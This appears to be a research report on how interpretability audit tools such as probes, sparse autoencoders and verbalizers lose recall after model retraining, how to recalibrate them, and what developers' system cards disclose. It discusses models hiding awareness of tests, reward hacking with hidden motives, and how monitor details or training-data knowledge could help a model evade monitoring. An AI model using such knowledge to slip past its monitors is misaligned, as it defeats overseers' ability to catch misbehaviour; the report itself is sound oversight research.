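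Engineers have a similar problem with artificial flaws. Koshti and colleagues distinguish flaws that engineers cut into a part from those that arise in manufacture or use. They call the relationship between the signals from different kinds of flaw a transfer function. Auditors of AI models have no established equivalent, but they could estimate a rough one using an earlier checkpoint that still misbehaved.

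Suppose the probe caught 60% of natural cases and 80% of written ones on the old checkpoint, and catches 40% of written ones on the new checkpoint. If the ratio between the two rates hasn't changed, it catches about 30% of natural cases on the new checkpoint. Retraining could change the ratio, so this is only an estimate, but it is probably better than assuming that the probe catches natural and written cases equally often.

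### Can a cheap measure of drift replace the test?

During training, a developer may save hundreds of checkpoints and want to run the full test on only a few. An easily computed measure of how the activations have moved could help choose them. The rotation angle alone is a poor guide. Duan's predictor ranks probes by their risk of failing, but it is meant only to set priorities for testing.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, developed a more informative measure for a related problem. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Before fine-tuning, they calculated a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy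 and confidence. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last token and calculated

change in trait = (new average − original average) · d

where d is the trait's direction. A regression model then used the seven changes to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. They fitted it separately for each of four language models, using earlier fine-tuning runs in which they had measured the rate of misaligned answers.

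A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from runs with new training data, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 others. Knowing which way the average activation had moved was much more useful than knowing only how far, since a version that used only the total distance missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints. A version with seven random directions missed 44%, and one with seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 37%.

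Harmless training can also move activations a long way. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned some models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers moved activations along the seven directions 72% as far as the dangerous ones did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, but no model trained on safe answers became dangerous. An auditor who ran a full test whenever activations moved far would often run it unnecessarily.

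The monitor is also a frozen tool and can fail in the same ways as a probe. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA runs and then applied it to runs that updated all the weights. The AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93, and at most 2.6% of safe checkpoints raised a false alarm, but the monitor missed about 21.5% of the dangerous ones at its old threshold. A version calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the share of missed checkpoints to 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

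Nghiem and colleagues' monitor predicts whether the model will misbehave, not whether an audit tool has gone stale. An auditor could try to predict staleness the same way, by recording how activations moved in many past updates and fitting a regression that predicts each tool's loss of recall. The past updates would have to include some in which tools failed. The monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints when its calibration data left out a dataset that had made all four models dangerous.

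A simpler check is to run the frozen probe on the same ordinary prompts before and after retraining and compare the scores. This needs no labels and detects shifts and rescaling. But it would miss the rotation in the earlier example, where the harmless activations stayed in place and only the harmful ones moved.

A quick measure can therefore justify testing early, but not skipping the test on a checkpoint that the auditor will report on. Skipping it would save little work for a probe with a labelled test set, because a full test needs only a few hundred prompts, compared with 115 per checkpoint for the trait monitor. It would save more when the auditor has to make new positive examples for each checkpoint or run a verbalizer that takes a lot of compute.

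### Accuracy can hide a loss of robustness

A probe that passes the test may still be close to failing. Reblitz-Richardson measures how close by adding random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. The less noise this takes, the more fragile the probe is.

To see how training data affect fragility, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early OLMo checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on writing by Darwin. New probes for moral content reached a peak accuracy between 74% and 75% on every copy. But after correcting for differences in activation size, the probes on the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 on the other two. This evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the difference from the copy trained on stories runs from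 0.01 to 0.91.

Correcting for activation size is essential because, without it, probes can appear to lose much of their robustness when they haven't. During OLMo's early pretraining, probe accuracy stayed near 95% from step 4,000 to step 36,000, while the noise the probes tolerated fell from 18.3 to 4.7. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size, tolerance was roughly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

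The experiments used probes fitted to each checkpoint and did not test whether probes that tolerate less noise fail sooner when training continues. Retraining also moves activations in particular directions, unlike random noise. Until someone tests whether noise tolerance predicts failure after retraining, an auditor can treat low tolerance as a reason to retest a probe early, but high tolerance is no reason to skip a test after the next update.

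## What does recalibration cost, and can it be made cheaper?

An auditor can often repair a tool that fails its test on a new checkpoint. The repairs range from one that needs about a thousand harmless prompts to one that takes hundreds of GPU-hours.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | 1,000 or more harmless prompts | Shifts and uniform rescaling | Rotation, features that fire in new contexts, lost information |
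| Realign activations | Several thousand unlabelled texts, run through both checkpoints | Also rotation and uneven rescaling | Concepts the old model lacked, lost information |
| Refit the probe | About 500 labelled examples | Also new contexts, if the examples cover them | Lost information |
| Rebuild a steering direction | Contrasting prompts and many test runs | A direction or strength that has changed | Behaviour that no longer depends on one direction |
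| Retrain a sparse autoencoder | 250 million to 5 billion tokens, and new feature labels | Features that have moved, and new concepts that are common in the training text | Concepts that are rare in that text |
| Retrain a verbalizer | Hundreds of GPU-hours for a 27-billion-parameter model | Representations that have moved, perhaps new concepts | False claims in the descriptions |

The order is by compute, but collecting labels can take longer than running the computation. Refitting a probe can take seconds, while collecting 500 labelled examples of a rare behaviour could take weeks.

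### Moving the threshold

To restore a false-positive rate of 1%, the auditor runs harmless prompts through the new checkpoint and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. In the earlier example where every score fell by 1.5 standard deviations, this raises recall from 9% back to 57%. With 1,000 prompts, only ten lie above the new threshold, so the true false-positive rate could be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

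Moving the threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 1% even if the probe no longer detects anything, so the auditor has to measure recall again afterward.

### Realigning activations

Realignment keeps the old probe and converts the new checkpoint's activations into ones it can read:

1. Collect several thousand texts, without labels.
2. Run each text through both checkpoints and record the activations at the probe's layer and token. This gives pairs x_old and x_new.
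3. Find the matrix A and vector c that make A·x_new + c as close as possible to x_old, by minimising the average squared distance.
4. For each new prompt, apply the old probe to the converted activation: score = w·(A·x_new + c) + b.
5. Test the result on labelled examples.

This kind of map is called affine. It can rotate, stretch and shift the activations but not bend them. The auditor can build the map into the probe by replacing w with Aᵀw and b with w·c + b, so running the probe takes no extra compute. One map also works for every probe that reads the same layer and token.

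In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much drift such a map can undo. Dingeto trained small transformers, with 256 numbers per activation, on 120,000 stories made by filling a template with names, places and objects. Probes read these details from the activations. When training continued, the old probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. The probes also failed in all six pairs when applied to models trained from different random starting weights.

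An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations fully restored the probes in all nine cases. These appear to be the three later checkpoints and the six pairs of separately trained models. Dingeto tried simpler maps on three of the cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and corrections of rank 1 or 4 (changes confined to one or four independent directions) recovered almost nothing. Full recovery required a correction of rank 16 to 64 that was not a pure rotation. Only one of the three cases was a later checkpoint of the same model, so they are weak evidence about retraining.

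Dingeto's models were tiny, but Duan's label-free repairs worked on chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models probably need more pairs. Each row of A has 257 unknowns in Dingeto's models, so 7,000 pairs give about 27 equations per unknown. A model with 4,096 numbers per activation would need about 112,000 pairs to keep the same ratio. Recalibration should still take only modest effort, because the auditor can record many tokens per text and can reduce the number of pairs needed by penalizing large entries in A.

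With ordinary least squares, realignment gives exactly the same result as fitting a new linear probe to reproduce the old probe's scores on the same texts. An auditor who has saved those scores therefore doesn't need the old checkpoint. But the realigned probe is also fitted to the old probe's mistakes.

The choice of texts for fitting the map matters for the same reason. Suppose the new model recognises certain scenarios as tests and the old one didn't. If the auditor fits the map on those scenarios, the new recognition counts as error, which the fitting minimises. If the auditor leaves them out, the map may be inaccurate there. It seems safer to fit the map on ordinary texts and then check it on known examples of the target.

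### Refitting the probe

A refitted probe needs labels, but it doesn't have to imitate the old one. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used 500 labelled answers per probe and another 50 to set the threshold. They had Gemma-3-1B respond to toxic online comments, labelled its answers with a text classifier, and fitted probes to the average activation over each answer.

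They then used preference training to make the model less toxic. They chose the preferred answers with the text classifier in one run and with probes in two others. The table compares old probes that were not used in the training with probes refitted afterwards. Before training, 23% of answers were toxic.

| What chose the preferred answers | Toxic answers after training | AUC of old probes | AUC of refitted probes |
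|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that refitting recovers high accuracy, but in these runs refitted probes never beat the old ones, and they did worse after training with the classifier. Their supervised fine-tuning runs support the conclusion better. When they penalised the model for high probe scores, the probes used in the penalty ended with an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, and refitted probes reached 0.957 to 0.973.

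The poor result with the classifier may come from having too few toxic answers to refit on. If Wehner and Fritz again used 500 answers, only about 55 would have been toxic, compared with about 115 before training. The result may also be noise, since they ran each condition once and, if they measured AUC on the same 100 prompts as the toxicity rate, only about 11 of the test answers were toxic.

Refitting requires more labelling as training makes the behaviour rarer. If 0.3% of transcripts are deceptive, as in the earlier example, an auditor would have to label about 17,000 transcripts to find 50 deceptive ones. Realignment avoids this labelling, which is a good reason to try it first.

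### Rebuilding steering directions

Calculating a new steering direction takes little compute. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. Finding a strength that works takes more compute, because the model has to generate answers at every strength tested. In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic varied the strength across nine alignment evaluations.

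An auditor can also convert an old steering direction v with an affine map. The new direction is A⁻¹v, because adding that to a new activation moves the converted activation by v. A probe's weights w instead become Aᵀw. The two formulas agree if A is a pure rotation, but Dingeto's results suggest that it often isn't. The conversion can't compensate for changes in later layers, so the auditor still has to test the direction's effect on behaviour.

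### Updating a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are typically trained on 250 million to 5 billion tokens, according to Karvonen (2025) in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) used about 500 million English tokens for Gemma 2 2B and stored the activations on disk. At two bytes per number, the activations for a single layer take up about 2.3 terabytes. Training had to read well over a gigabyte per second to keep eight A100 GPUs busy.

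Low-precision arithmetic can reduce the computing resources needed for recalibration. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire used it to train an SAE with more than a million features on one GPU. The models were small, with 2 and 3 billion parameters.

A short fine-tune of an existing SAE might be enough, but the evidence is indirect. SAE training normally rewards only accurate reconstruction of activations. For the last 25 million tokens of training, Karvonen also penalised reconstructions that changed the model's predictions. This removed 20 to 50% of the extra loss from replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, though results on other tests of the SAE's usefulness were mixed. The model itself hadn't changed, so the experiment doesn't show that 25 million tokens can repair an SAE after its model is retrained.

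A short fine-tune is likely to miss rare concepts. If a concept appears on one token in a million, a fine-tune on 25 million tokens will include only about 25 examples of it. The fine-tuning data should therefore include text related to whatever the retraining targeted.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) fine-tuned the model to fit a fixed SAE, rather than adapting the SAE to the model. This removed 30 to 55% of the extra loss caused by inserting the SAE into the model. The method is poorly suited to an audit unless the developer releases the adapted model, since the auditor would otherwise be examining a model that nobody will use.

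The auditor also has to label new features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a 30% overlap in features. At that rate, an auditor who trained a 131,000-feature SAE from scratch might have to label about 92,000 features again. Starting from the old SAE should preserve more features, but the auditor would still have to check that each label fits.

Researchers have also tried to follow features from one checkpoint to the next. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate SAE on each checkpoint, then pairs features one to one to maximize the total similarity of their activations on the same samples. It accepts a pair only if the similarity is at least 0.5. An auditor could use this to carry labels forward, but would want a stricter cutoff for features that matter to safety. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*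 (2024) presents SAE-Track, a method for producing a continual series of SAEs during training.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) instead trains one dictionary for the weights that turn final activations into next-token scores, across many checkpoints of Pythia-160M. Each checkpoint gets its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number is meant to refer to the same thing in all of them. An SAE trained only on the last checkpoint failed on early ones, and 32 separately trained SAEs had no common numbering. The shared dictionary solves both problems but needs many more parameters.

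### Retraining a verbalizer

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take the most compute to replace. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days of reinforcement learning on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, to raise the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. This excludes the initial supervised training on text summaries. Variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal improvement takes more steps than the last.

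Auditors can save some of this by accepting a slightly worse NLA. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and the variance it explained fell from 75% to 70%. Auditors can also reuse the summaries for each new checkpoint, because the summaries describe the text and not the model's activations.

The old NLA may often be good enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually train NLAs from early post-training snapshots of Claude models and report that they transfer well to other versions, though they didn't study this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that most NLAs still worked after light fine-tuning, but one was unusable after much heavier training.

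Training an old NLA further may be a compromise between reusing it unchanged and training a new one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained existing NLAs to describe differences between two models' activations. On models with secret words that the training hadn't included, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Because of the compute required, they trained NLAs only for these two models, their smallest. The experiment shows that an NLA can adapt to a new kind of input without being retrained from scratch, but it doesn't show how much training an NLA would need after an ordinary model update.

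There is some evidence that building a verbalizer from the new checkpoint is worthwhile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, partly from invented research documents, to exploit flaws in the reward models used to train AI systems. They started an NLA from this model's weights and trained it only on generic text. Its descriptions still sometimes named the invented research, probably because the verbalizer had inherited knowledge of it from those weights.

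Anthropic reports that AI agents with the NLA found the model's hidden motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same generic text didn't reliably help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't compare this NLA with one built from an earlier checkpoint, so it is unclear how much the inherited knowledge contributed.

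### Training the model to stay readable

A developer can also try to keep chosen information easy to read. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers to the model during training and minimises

total loss = language-modelling loss + weight × classifiers' loss

The classifiers predict known facts about the text, and the second term trains the model to keep those facts readable in its activations. Unlike training against a deception probe, this term doesn't reward the model for a low score.

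Dingeto tested RECAP by continuing to pretrain Pythia-160M with classifiers that predicted which common words had appeared recently. For 64 words, newly fitted probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. Language-modelling loss rose by 0.010 nats (about 1% higher perplexity), with a 95% interval of −0.015 to +0.034, which includes zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats (15 to 22% higher perplexity).

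The benefit fades quickly when the developer stops using the classifiers. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, AUC had fallen to between 0.83 and 0.85, and after 2,000 steps to about 0.80, close to the level without RECAP. Using the classifiers on every tenth step kept AUC between 0.85 and 0.90, which preserved about half of the original gain or less. This schedule worked better for identifying which word had appeared eight tokens earlier, where accuracy stayed at 89%.

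RECAP doesn't remove the need to refit probes. Dingeto fitted new probes for every measurement, so the results don't show that a frozen probe would still work after retraining. RECAP prevents the loss of readable information, which seems to be the rarer problem. A program can produce the word labels by checking which words a text contains, but labels for deception would be much harder to produce at the scale of training. RECAP also gave no advantage for words that it hadn't targeted.

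### Risks of replacing a tool

A refitted probe may detect a different concept under the same name. Comparing its weights with the old probe's won't show whether this has happened, because probes for the same concept can have very different weights. Wehner and Fritz found low cosine similarity between toxicity probes fitted on different samples from the same model. A better check is to run each probe on its own checkpoint, using the same texts, and read the cases where they disagree. If most disagreements are of one kind, such as misleading omissions, the probe's target has probably changed.

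Recalibration may also make old and new results hard to compare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive both before and after retraining. An old probe with 57% recall leads reviewers to about 17 of them, and a refitted probe with 80% recall leads reviewers to 24. Deception appears to have risen by about 40%, although the true number is the same. Dividing each count by the probe's recall gives about 30 both times, so the auditor needs to measure recall for both probes.

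Verbalizers are harder to compare because each pair of verbalizer and reconstructor can develop its own conventions. In one of Dingeto's artificial stories, a character carries a compass through a forest. The verbalizer's description mentioned a mirror and a market instead, and the reconstruction depended on those false words. Conventions like this appeared in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor relied on them much less. A word that becomes more common in a new verbalizer's descriptions may therefore reflect a new convention rather than a change in the model.

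Labels made with an old tool can pass on its blind spots. If an auditor uses the old probe's confirmed flags as positive examples and unflagged transcripts as negatives, any deception the old probe missed gets labelled honest, and the refitted probe learns to ignore it. A test set labelled the same way won't reveal the problem, so at least some positives have to come from a source that doesn't depend on the old tool.

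Bad starting labels can also persist in a verbalizer. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared an NLA that started from ordinary summaries with one that started from deliberately false ones. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, but only 0.7% of the second's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the first's. In another run, every starting description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed the demand within 100 iterations. Training seems to remove text that wastes space, but it can keep false claims if the reconstructor can use them. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the starting labels were sound.

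## What do AI developers do now, and what do the rules require?

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 cards describe its interpretability tools in enough detail for readers to ask which checkpoint each tool came from, where Anthropic applied it, and whether Anthropic published a test of it on the new checkpoint.

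### Anthropic's tools and checkpoints

In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that its evaluations use the final checkpoint unless it says otherwise. Its study of the model's internals is an exception. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one post-training checkpoint and built an activation verbalizer from an earlier version of the model. It then studied various early versions, whose behaviour it warns may not fully represent the final model's.

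The table covers this card and the cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Its last column refers to the parts of each card about the model's internals.

| Model | Tool | Fitted on | Applied to | Published transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | SAE | One post-training checkpoint | Transcripts from post-training, various early versions | None mentioned |
| Mythos Preview (April) | Verbalizer | An earlier version | Various early versions | None mentioned |
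| Mythos 5 (June) | Probes | Not stated | Every transcript during most of post-training | None mentioned |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | Not stated | Transcripts from training and audits, several checkpoints | None mentioned |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | NLA | Not stated | An early checkpoint | None mentioned |

Anthropic may have run transfer tests without publishing them. Its researchers have reported elsewhere that NLAs transfer well between versions of Claude, but said they hadn't studied this carefully.

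Anthropic ran its probes much more widely for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Because the model kept changing during post-training, Anthropic must have either used the same probes on many checkpoints or refitted them, but it doesn't specify which in the card. If the probes stayed fixed and flagged less late in training, the model could have been behaving better or the probes could have gone stale.

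For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes only an NLA, and all the activations came from an early checkpoint. If the NLA came from the same checkpoint, it wasn't stale. But Anthropic then had to assume that its findings also applied to the final model, even though later training may have changed the behaviour.

Anthropic also used the Mythos 5.1 NLA on transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. An AI investigator used the NLA to look for thoughts that the model hadn't expressed. If the NLA were stale, some of its explanations would be incomplete or wrong, but the transcripts would still be flagged. Staleness matters more for the Mythos 5 probes, which helped determine which transcripts were examined.

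Google's published work on probes for Gemini focuses more on changes in the input. Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes still worked on longer inputs, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. A probe that passes these tests on one checkpoint can still fail on the next.

### A threshold with a missing date

Anthropic set its flagging threshold for features in Mythos Preview at the 99th percentile of a calibration set. The card doesn't specify which checkpoint produced the calibration activations or whether Anthropic recomputed them as training continued.

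If Anthropic kept the old threshold, a downward shift in the feature's activations could have made the flags disappear. If it recomputed the threshold on each checkpoint, the feature would always flag about 1% of transcripts similar to the calibration set, so a steady number of flags wouldn't be evidence that the feature still worked. Either way, a reader would need to know how many known examples of the target the feature caught on the later checkpoint.

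### The checks that Anthropic publishes

The cards do contain other evidence about whether the tools work. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the verbalizer on 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, a programming assistant. The verbalizer detected hidden awareness of being tested in seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%. In the automated audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. The verbalizer therefore detected hidden awareness in more than 3.8% of audit turns, over ten times the rate in ordinary use.

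This is evidence that the verbalizer could still detect something, since a completely stale tool would probably not distinguish so sharply between audits and ordinary work. But the comparison doesn't measure recall, because a verbalizer that detected one case in ten could produce the same pattern. Anthropic also notes that false alarms might be more common in high-stakes conversations than in the coding sessions it used as a control.

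The same audits contain a possible positive control, because in some turns the model openly wrote that it might be in a test. An auditor can roughly estimate the verbalizer's recall on those turns by counting how many it also flagged. The card divides the aware turns into those with open awareness, those where the verbalizer detected awareness, and those with both, which is enough for this estimate. Recall could be lower when the model doesn't state its awareness, but the estimate would come from the versions under audit and need no new data.

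For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three kinds of test-awareness measures: probes built from contrasting prompts, an NLA, and a follow-up question asking the model how likely the conversation was to be artificial. All three gave higher scores to audits than to real use, and to more suspicious scenarios. These are useful checks on the model under audit, but they agreed only weakly with each other. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of awareness or that some may be noisy or flawed. Anthropic had already found that a probe for Mythos Preview was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

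The disagreement was largest for audits based on real Claude Code sessions. The probes gave these audits about the same scores as real use, so an auditor who relied on them might have concluded that the model couldn't tell the two apart. The NLA and the follow-up question both indicated markedly more awareness. The follow-up question doesn't use activations, so its agreement with the NLA is some evidence that the probes missed some of the model's awareness. But Anthropic points out that the question itself can make a model suspicious, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

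Anthropic had adjusted the probe scores by comparing them with scores from real use. If the comparison scores come from the new model, this can correct for a shift or rescaling, but not for a rotation. The disagreement also doesn't prove that the probes were stale, because even a new probe can measure its target poorly.

A measure that doesn't depend on activations is especially useful for tracking a trend. Anthropic used an NLA to study a version of Mythos 5 and found that thoughts about how its work would be graded became more common during training. The card doesn't specify whether Anthropic refitted the NLA for each checkpoint, so part of the trend could come from the NLA responding differently to later checkpoints. But a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase. Both increases occurred mainly in coding tasks where the model could gain by exploiting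 an AI grader. General drift in the activations wouldn't easily explain this, so the trend is probably real, though its size is less certain.

Anthropic also repeated its steering experiments on the new model, Mythos 5. It subtracted test-awareness vectors at a strength of 0.1 in Mythos Preview and 0.01 in Mythos 5, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. All three vectors reduced open mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour overall in Mythos Preview, but only one clearly did both in Mythos 5, where some control vectors affected misbehaviour by a similar amount. The strength, the scenarios and one of the vectors had also changed, so retraining may not explain the difference. Still, an auditor who assumed the April result held in June would have been too confident about what the vectors did.

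### Comparing different models

The problem becomes harder when a developer compares scores from several models. Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. In their system card, Anthropic reports how often the model's internal awareness of being tested seemed to affect a choice it made. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10.

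*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, did so on 36% and 32%. The simplest explanation is that Mythos 5.2 acts on its awareness of tests more often, but the comparison depends on the tools detecting awareness equally well in every model. If the true rate were 50% in both Mythos models and there were no false alarms, recall of 70% on Mythos 5.1 and 86% on Mythos 5.2 would produce the reported rates. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out requires knowing the tools' recall on both models.

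cheema makes a different criticism, that Anthropic gives little indication of how much test awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Answering that would probably take a steering experiment, and the experimenter would first have to show that the steering vectors still work on the new model.

### What triggers a new evaluation

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. If it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model's capabilities and tendencies affect the analysis. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

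Increased capability is a sensible trigger for reassessing what a model could do, but a poor one for retesting a probe. In Duan's experiments, light fine-tuning lowered the AUC of nearly half the frozen probes by at least 0.05, yet a developer would be unlikely to call the resulting models significantly more capable. An update meant only to make a model refuse more requests could therefore make a safety probe unreliable without triggering a reassessment.

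The framework also covers the model rather than the tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from the company's alignment assessment, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists four limitations of this argument: models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some harmful behaviour might appear only in particular contexts. The report doesn't list stale tools as a separate limitation, though they could lead Anthropic to underestimate how often models recognise tests.

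Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The California law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

The EU code comes closer to covering the tools. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the version the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories commit to updating a model's safety report if they have reason to think the report's case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Grounds include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, and developments that materially undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations (how well their results apply outside the test). The code also requires evaluations to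 have internal validity, so that a result doesn't come from a flaw in the method.

A clean result from a stale probe would arguably fail this standard. But the code covers the validity of measurements only in general, and these provisions don't mention interpretability tools or require anyone to measure a probe's recall after retraining. Developers must recognise for themselves that a stale tool threatens validity. A developer could comply in good faith without noticing that an old probe needed testing, particularly if its safety case relied mainly on behavioural tests.

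### The case for a published record

A more specific rule could require developers to publish a revalidation record. For each tool, the record would list the checkpoint the tool came from, the checkpoints where the developer used it, and how many known positives and negatives it classified correctly on the last checkpoint where it was used. The developer would also state where the positives came from and whether the threshold had changed.

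The main argument for such a record is that outsiders need to know a tool's recall to interpret a low rate, such as the 7.6% of audit turns in which Anthropic found test awareness. Kaur makes the same argument about attempts to provoke harmful outputs.

Developers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring had helped it find, in both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. If the flags disappear after such a fix, the developer will want to believe that the fix worked. A test on known positives is most valuable at that point, and developers would find it harder to skip the test if they were required to publish the result.

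For some probes, the test would take very little work. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, and tested them on roughly 6,500 other harmful prompts. The labels describe the text of the prompts, so they stay correct when the model changes, and a developer with such a dataset can reuse it on a new checkpoint. If the test prompts were independent, the measured recall would be accurate to within about one percentage point. Many of them are variations on the same questions, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the dataset is still far bigger than most auditors would need.

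### The case against

The most obvious objection to revalidation is that it takes too much time and computing power. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 nine to twelve weeks apart, and it released several other models as well. It set aside only 24 hours for an alignment review before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview. Training a new NLA for Gemma-3-27B, a much smaller model, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

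However, a record would only require a developer to test its existing tool. The developer could run an old NLA on a few dozen known positives during a short review and decide later whether to retrain it. It could also limit the requirement to checkpoints it releases or uses widely. Testing is harder for tools that need new positives for each checkpoint, such as a probe for deception in the model's own answers.

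The methods are also immature, with no accepted way to tell whether a model internally represents a situation as a test when its output doesn't mention it. There is therefore no agreed set of positive examples for measuring recall. A required number could look more precise than it is, and a developer could score well by choosing obvious examples. These are strong reasons not to set a fixed pass mark but weaker reasons not to publish results, because readers can discount a result if they know the positive examples were all open statements such as "this is a test". Anthropic published conflicting measures of test awareness that it couldn't fully explain, and they are more informative than a single figure would have been.

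A badly designed rule could also discourage developers from looking inside their models. If only developers that publish interpretability results had to validate their tools, a developer could avoid the work by publishing none. Anthropic's cards include many individual examples with warnings that the tools may be wrong, and it would be a loss if the company withheld them because it couldn't measure recall. A rule could therefore require the record only when a developer reports a rate or treats the absence of flags as evidence of safety. An NLA description of a single transcript can be a useful lead even if the NLA misses most similar cases.

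The last objection is that publishing details of a monitor could help people evade it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that they didn't test their probes against attackers who knew about them and targeted them directly. The probes might do worse against such attackers, partly because they are built into the model under attack. A record that included the test prompts, the threshold and the kinds of request the probe missed could show people how to misuse the model.

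For alignment audits, the concern is that the model itself might learn about the tools. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Mythos 5.1, so the model's training data could have included the April card for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic already discloses a good deal about these tools, including the exact wording of some of the contrasting prompts. Also publishing how many known positives a tool caught would give a model little extra help in evading it.

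A developer can also publish less than it gives to a regulator. Under the EU code, the full safety report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and Anthropic already publishes its risk report with redactions. The public version of a revalidation record could list the checkpoints, the number and source of the positives, and the recall, while the examples and thresholds stayed confidential. For monitors that block misuse, even the recall might have to stay confidential. Outsiders would then have to trust the regulator, but they would know that somebody had tested the monitor on the model in use.
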